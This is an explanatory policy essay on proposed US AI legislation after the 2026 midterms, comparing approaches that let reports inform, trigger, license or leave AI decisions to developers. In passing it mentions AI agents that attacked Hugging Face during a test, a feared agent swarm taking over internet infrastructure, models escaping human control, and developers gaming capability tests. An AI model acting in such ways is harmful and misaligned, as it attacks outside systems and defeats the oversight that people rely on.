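Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by Transformer that month, judged that the result had made strong AI legislation much more likely. Before the election, some Democrats had feared that Republicans would push through their own bill in the last weeks of the old Congress, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The possible bills were the July FRONTIER Act and one that Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly negotiating but seemed far from agreeing on.

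Little time remains for that, because the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the July FRONTIER Act beyond its introduction and referral to two House committees. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and Beyer says its sponsors are consulting experts and the relevant committees on the text. Supporters of all three proposals will almost certainly have to start again in the new Congress, so the December versions are best understood as opening positions.

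A Democratic majority can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would probably need some Republican support. President Trump, who opposed federal AI legislation as recently as September, would then have to sign the bill or let it become law without his signature. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

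State law may be the hardest part of that negotiation. The FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors in July, when it would have displaced the state frontier laws, but the revised version, which would leave those laws in place, has none. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office promoted the July bill as a national framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and the administration's main complaint is the patchwork of state rules. But not all Republicans want to override the states. Maloy supports the SAFE AI Act partly because it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

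Blocking powers may be less of an obstacle than they were. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". A kill switch is much narrower than a license for every release, and it could attract members who would reject the MONITOR Act. Lawmakers would still have to settle which reports officials would receive before deciding whether to use the switch.

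## Should reported information decide how AI is developed and deployed?

Supporters of the bills in Congress disagree about when officials should be able to stop a model, partly because they disagree about what reports are for. Suppose a developer tells the government that a model it uses in-house can hijack thousands of outside computers without human help. Some people think officials should use the report to warn possible victims and write better laws. Others think the report should give officials limited power over the model, and still others think the developer should have needed approval much earlier. Critics of regulation would leave the decision about the model to the developer, its customers and the courts.

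| View | What officials may do with the report | What happens to the model if officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Inform** | Warn others, study the risk and propose laws | The developer decides |
| **Act on a trigger** | Delay or restrict the model under set conditions | The developer decides, once any fixed wait ends |
| **Require approval** | Refuse permission | The developer may not go ahead |
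| **Leave it to developers** | Enforce ordinary laws, if they receive a report at all | The developer decides, and may have to pay for any harm |

### Reports as evidence for later laws

The argument for informing officials without giving them control starts from what Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench a policy that doesn't work, and a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, while leaving safety practices to the companies, which have much of the technical expertise.

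The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom requested in 2024. The report counts predictions, simulations and the history of other industries as evidence, alongside harm that has already happened, so it does not ask legislators to wait for a disaster. It also warns that early choices about a technology can be hard to reverse, which is a reason to start collecting information soon and to be careful about other measures.

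They expected incident reports to be useful even if agencies gained no new powers over AI. If reports showed that a model was giving dangerous medical advice, for example, a health regulator might be able to act under laws it already enforces. Where no agency had the power to act, the reports would show legislators which law was missing.

This position doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", but opponents of the next law can always ask for another year of data. Mondaq's *California AI policy report outlines proposed comprehensive regulatory framework* points out another difficulty. The 2025 report proposed to "trust but verify" an industry in which it had found "systemic opacity". Compulsory reporting is a sensible response to opacity only if it covers the right events, and SB 53's definition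 of an incident leaves out most break-ins that hurt nobody. Evidence collected under that definition could make AI look safer than it is.

### Reports as triggers for limited powers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants reports to have consequences. By June 2026, he was calling for mandatory tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). On November 30, he outlined a fuller law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

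Parekh (2026) summarizes the proposal in *AI*, a newsletter post. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would assess a model's risks whenever they started training it or using it in-house, and would disclose serious incidents. Government or licensed private testers would examine models and could block both releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. If a model crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in its safety and security, the developer could not train or deploy it.

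The most unusual element is a waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help build the next one. Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors faster and faster. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, during which staff may still use the new model for safety and security work.

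The legal wait would apply to a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, whether or not anyone had found it dangerous. Officials would not have to predict a catastrophe, but they would have to define "significantly", and a developer whose model was close to the threshold would have a reason to choose tests on which the model scored poorly.

The table shows how much time each version of the wait would add if six more generations of models follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Häggström (2026) makes this assumption in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and calls it optimistic.

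| Length of wait | A model finished on March 1 may help build its successor from | Most the waits could add over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | March 15 | 84 days |
| 60 days | April 30 | 360 days |
| 90 days | May 30 | 540 days |

The actual delay would be shorter, because engineers could keep working with older models during each wait. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on the subject, that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The 60-to-90-day version might add close to that much time if everything else stayed the same, while the 14-day version adds less than three months. Häggström, who had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, thinks the only safe course is to stop.

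The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between the two versions as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep releasing models. That is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it also supports Amodei's case for a law, because a company that waits 90 days may lose customers to rivals that don't wait.

The proposal is weakest where it relies on distinguishing safety research from forbidden research. Some safety techniques also make models more useful, so a developer could do a good deal of forbidden research during the wait and honestly describe it as safety. The company's internal evaluators might notice, but they would need a rule for deciding which research is allowed. The proposed power to block internal training also goes well beyond a limited response to a report. If officials set the capability thresholds low, developers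 would need government agreement for every major training run, which would effectively be a licensing system.

### No model without approval

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Others have proposed requiring government permission earlier. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman have now called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with developers having to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold. If a government judged that proof, this would be a license to train. Senator Sanders goes further and wants to pause advanced AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress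 With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

The case for approval concerns who should bear the risk when nobody knows whether a new model is safe, which will often happen. A trigger doesn't help then, because there is no alarming fact to report, and the developer may go ahead. Under licensing, the developer must wait until it produces better evidence. The people whom a catastrophe would hurt have not agreed to take the risk, and learning that a model is dangerous only when it harms them does them little good.

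A release license would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were part of a test. That is a good reason to license training as well as releases. But officials deciding on a training run would have to judge a model that does not exist yet, so in practice they would be approving the developer's security, monitoring and emergency plans. Those are easier to inspect than a future model's behavior, but they are weaker evidence of whether the model will be safe.

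Licensing lacks a standard that a developer could meet. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) observed in June that the Trump administration itself did not seem to know which safety practices would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. A drugmaker can run a trial and count how many patients recover, but nobody has an equivalent trial for whether a model will escape human control.

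A licensing office without a standard for approval might refuse every application, which amounts to a ban, or approve any application with enough paperwork. Supporters of a ban would accept the first outcome. Other supporters of licensing need to explain what evidence would justify approval, because delaying a safe model by a year also harms people if the model would have sped up medical research.

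### Leaving the decision to developers, customers and courts

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". The phrase usually describes a regulator that ends up serving the companies it supervises. Sacks uses it to mean that large companies want rules that start-ups can't afford. He calls risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and thinks they make no sense for the many small custom models that businesses use.

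A fixed compliance cost would take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue, and investors would notice the difference. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.2% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in annual revenue and 20% at one with $100 million.

Exempting small companies is the obvious remedy, and Amodei's proposal and the state laws both do it in some form, but Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them higher compliance costs. Exemptions also have a safety drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and customize, leaving few guardrails. A broader exemption would better address Sacks's objection but do less about those models.

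Regulatory capture also explains Anthropic's leaked draft bill better than it explains the company's proposed waiting period. The bill would let developers pay their own evaluators, and it left some safety advocates "viscerally angry", according to Stanciuc. Under the waiting period, a start-up that never trains a frontier model would not have to wait, while the company with the most capable model would lose up to three months of that model's help. It would be odd for Anthropic to propose a rule that burdens the leader most if it were only trying to protect its position.

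That doesn't make Amodei disinterested, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that his ideas had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. But other large developers have asked for rules too. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation". Such statements can't settle the dispute over regulatory capture, because companies seeking it would make them too.

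Without special rules, the pressure on AI developers to be careful would come from customers and lawsuits. Both work well for ordinary failures, since a bank that loses money because of an unreliable model can switch suppliers or sue. But they work badly for a catastrophe, because the victims of a cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer, and a court can only award damages after the harm. A company also can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $100 billion built a model that did $300 billion of damage, other people would bear two thirds of the loss, so even a rational developer would spend too little on prevention.

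Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. He argues that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits when it has failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of Anthropic, agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

### What officials can know, and what they could do with it

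Much of the disagreement is about whether officials can judge a model better than the company that made it. The company knows more about the model, and the science of evaluating models is immature. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. But the company has money at stake, and officials have some knowledge that it lacks, such as classified information about weapons and foreign hackers.

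Officials need to be able to recognize a bad argument, but they don't need to know more than the developer about everything. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that outsiders can recognize bad arguments, in one case using only the company's own document. That ability is enough to justify asking for more evidence, and perhaps a short delay while the company provides it, but it is a weaker basis for a permanent refusal.

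This distinction matters because tests are imperfect. Suppose officials test 200 models over several years and ten of them are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Officials would flag eight dangerous models and 19 safe ones, and miss two dangerous ones.

If every flag led to a lasting ban, more than two thirds of the banned models would be safe. If a flag instead led to a month of closer testing, the 19 safe models would each be delayed by a month, which may be justified to catch eight dangerous ones. Neither policy would catch the two dangerous models that passed, so a regulator would still need incident reports after release. These numbers are invented, but the share of false flags rises as dangerous models become rarer, until almost all flags are false.

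Even if officials had no power to delay anything, they could use the report about hijacked computers to tell network operators which flaws to fix. If rival developers were only months from the same capability, that might protect more people than holding back one model. Judging by the Commerce Department's estimate for its 2024 proposal, the paperwork would cost far less than training a model. A more serious drawback is that a government database of developers' weaknesses would be a very attractive target for spies.

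Warnings about a dangerous AI model help only when there is a defense against the threat. Network operators can install a patch within days, but nobody can distribute a vaccine against a new pathogen that quickly. Knowing about a dangerous model is therefore of little immediate use to officials who have no power over it, particularly when the risks are biological.

### Whether power over models invites abuse

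*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026) makes the Cato Institute's case against letting officials decide which models are safe enough to release. Londoño predicts that officials would punish companies they disliked, and points to politically motivated reviews of medicines at the Food and Drug Administration. He argues that the temptation would be stronger with AI because people use it to write and make images, and politicians care about the content.

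Londoño does want Congress to create a regulatory regime by statute, limited to significant risks and with clear checks on the regulators. He argues that the informal system of 2026 is even worse than an FDA for AI would be. A formal agency has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks, companies can appeal its decisions, and Congress defines what it may do. Under the informal system, Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get its models back. In November, Londoño's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) called for light-touch legislation that could survive a presidential veto.

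Cato therefore objects mainly to unlimited discretion, and a narrow trigger could satisfy much of that objection. The objection also raises a problem for people who want reports only to inform. With no AI law to use in June 2026, officials used export controls. Denying a government a narrow power leaves its broad ones in place, and officials who read an alarming report will look for a way to respond.

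A statute would reduce abuse only if it closed those other routes, at least for the risks it covers. Even then, officials would face less legal risk in using a power Congress had plainly granted than they did in using export controls against Anthropic, which would make it easier to use often. A later president could appoint a regulator who found "significant risk" mostly in the models of unfriendly companies. Published reasons would make that harder to hide, but they would not prevent it.

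### Rivals and sudden harm

Parekh reports Amodei's view that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A single 90-day wait could therefore use up half of a six-month lead, and two could use up all of it.

Even in this worst case, the wait would restrict only one use of one model, and the developer could keep using older ones. A law would also bind all American companies at once, so they wouldn't have to fear losing ground to a domestic rival, which is the more immediate threat for most of them. To address competition from China, Amodei wants tighter export controls at the same time. He also welcomes the White House's agreement to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, though a hotline wouldn't slow AI development in either country.

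Delay can even protect a lead if the developer spends the time on security. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to at least January, and Amodei says the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. A rival gains far more from stealing a model's weights than from getting an extra six weeks to catch up. The argument about rivals is therefore strongest against long or open-ended delays, and against rules that foreign developers could ignore while selling to American customers.

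The other argument about time is that harm could come suddenly. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that he worried a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure within six to twelve months, or between March and September 2027, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The swarm he described would be as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable.

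A law that waits for evidence is slow by comparison. California will publish its first summary of incidents in January 2027. A law passed in response that year would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, unless two thirds of legislators passed it as an urgent measure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a day to say hello to another tree.

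His forecast could easily be wrong. He gave no probability, and he runs a company that benefits when people think its technology is powerful. But anyone who thinks sudden harm is a realistic possibility has a reason to consider emergency powers separately from detailed safety standards, although the evidence dilemma combines the two decisions. Legislators could create a narrow emergency power now, because they can't do it during the emergency, and leave detailed standards until they know more. An unused emergency power entrenches much less than a mistaken detailed standard.

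How well an emergency power works also depends on the information officials have. The swarm that Amodei describes might do its damage within hours, and officials who learned about it from a report due in 72 hours would be too late to stop it. Protection against harm that fast depends on what the developer had to do beforehand, which is the best argument for waiting periods and approval.

### Limiting how officials use reports

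A use restriction is one of several designs that try to keep some of the benefit of acting on reports while reducing the drawbacks. It addresses the objection that developers will say less if their reports can hurt them. It can protect the company by barring fines and lawsuits based on a report, or protect the model by barring any restriction on it. Lawmakers should specify which protection they intend. For most developers, a delayed model would cost far more than a fine, so immunity from fines alone may not make them much more candid. Protecting the model as well would give them a much stronger reason to report, but officials could then learn of a coming attack and have no power to prevent it.

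A restriction also has to cover what investigators learn indirectly. Once officials have read a report, they know which records to ask for, and they could fine the company based on those records instead. The aviation rule also protects information derived from a report. But a company might then confess to a serious violation to put it beyond the regulator's reach. Congress could limit the protection to prompt and complete reports, and exclude cases in which someone was hurt.

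Another way to answer the same objection is to have one office collect reports and another enforce the law, as in aviation, where NASA collects pilots' safety reports and the FAA enforces the rules. This also makes political abuse harder, since a White House that wanted to punish a company would need the cooperation of two offices. But enforcement would be slower and less informed, because the people who had read a developer's reports for two years would have to explain an urgent danger to officials who had not. An exception for imminent danger would help, but if it is broad, developers will treat the two offices as one. Putting both offices inside the Commerce Department under the same secretary would have much the same effect.

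Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors supports the opposite approach, because the agency that examines a bank's books can usually also order changes. To the extent that banks are candid, it is because the supervisor can demand the records anyway and the law protects what they hand over. For example, a bank can give its supervisor legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against everyone else. This model suits an industry of a few large companies in constant contact with their regulator, and frontier AI is closer to that than to thousands of pilots reporting anonymously. The model works only if the supervisor is competent and, unlike METR at Anthropic, hard for the company to dismiss.

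### Limiting when officials act

Setting triggers in advance addresses the complaint that nobody knows what makes a model too dangerous. Developers could use the list of triggers to plan, and officials would find it harder to single out a company they disliked.

Under Anthropic's leaked draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened harm above California's casualty or damage thresholds, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). These thresholds are precise, but applying them to a model that has not yet caused harm requires a forecast. It is easier to establish whether a model entered a computer system without permission or completed a particular simulated attack.

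Even measurements can be uncertain. If Congress had set a trigger at a doubling in the pace of a company's AI research, METR's figures for Anthropic would have fallen above or below it depending on which reasonable assumptions were used. A precise trigger also misses dangers that nobody thought of, and developers can learn to stay just below it. In June Anthropic (2026) published a framework with obligations for developers of the most capable models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company wants the criteria for coverage reviewed at least once a year and compute thresholds eventually replaced with capability thresholds. Regular reviews would keep the triggers current but sacrifice some of the predictability that justified them.

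Time limits address the objection that a temporary hold will become permanent. American merger law provides an example. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then usually wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, but they must go to court to stop the deal.

A similar rule for AI would let officials test a model before release, and let the developer release it if they found no problems or didn't act in time. But some tests take longer than the time allowed. If officials can pause the deadline whenever they need more data, they can extend a 30-day review to a year. If they can't, a developer can wait until the 29th day to send its answers, leaving officials little time to check them. A mistake would also be harder to correct than in a merger. A court can order a company to sell a business it should not have bought, but nobody can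 recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them.

Court review lets a developer challenge a restriction before someone other than the regulator. Requiring a judge's approval first offers the most protection against abuse, but the model may stay in use during the case. If officials can act first and defend the order in court within days, the public is safer, but the developer is harmed if they are wrong. Either way, some of the evidence may be classified, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. Judges are also much better at judging whether officials followed the statute than whether a model is dangerous, so court review protects developers better against a political vendetta than against an honest technical error.
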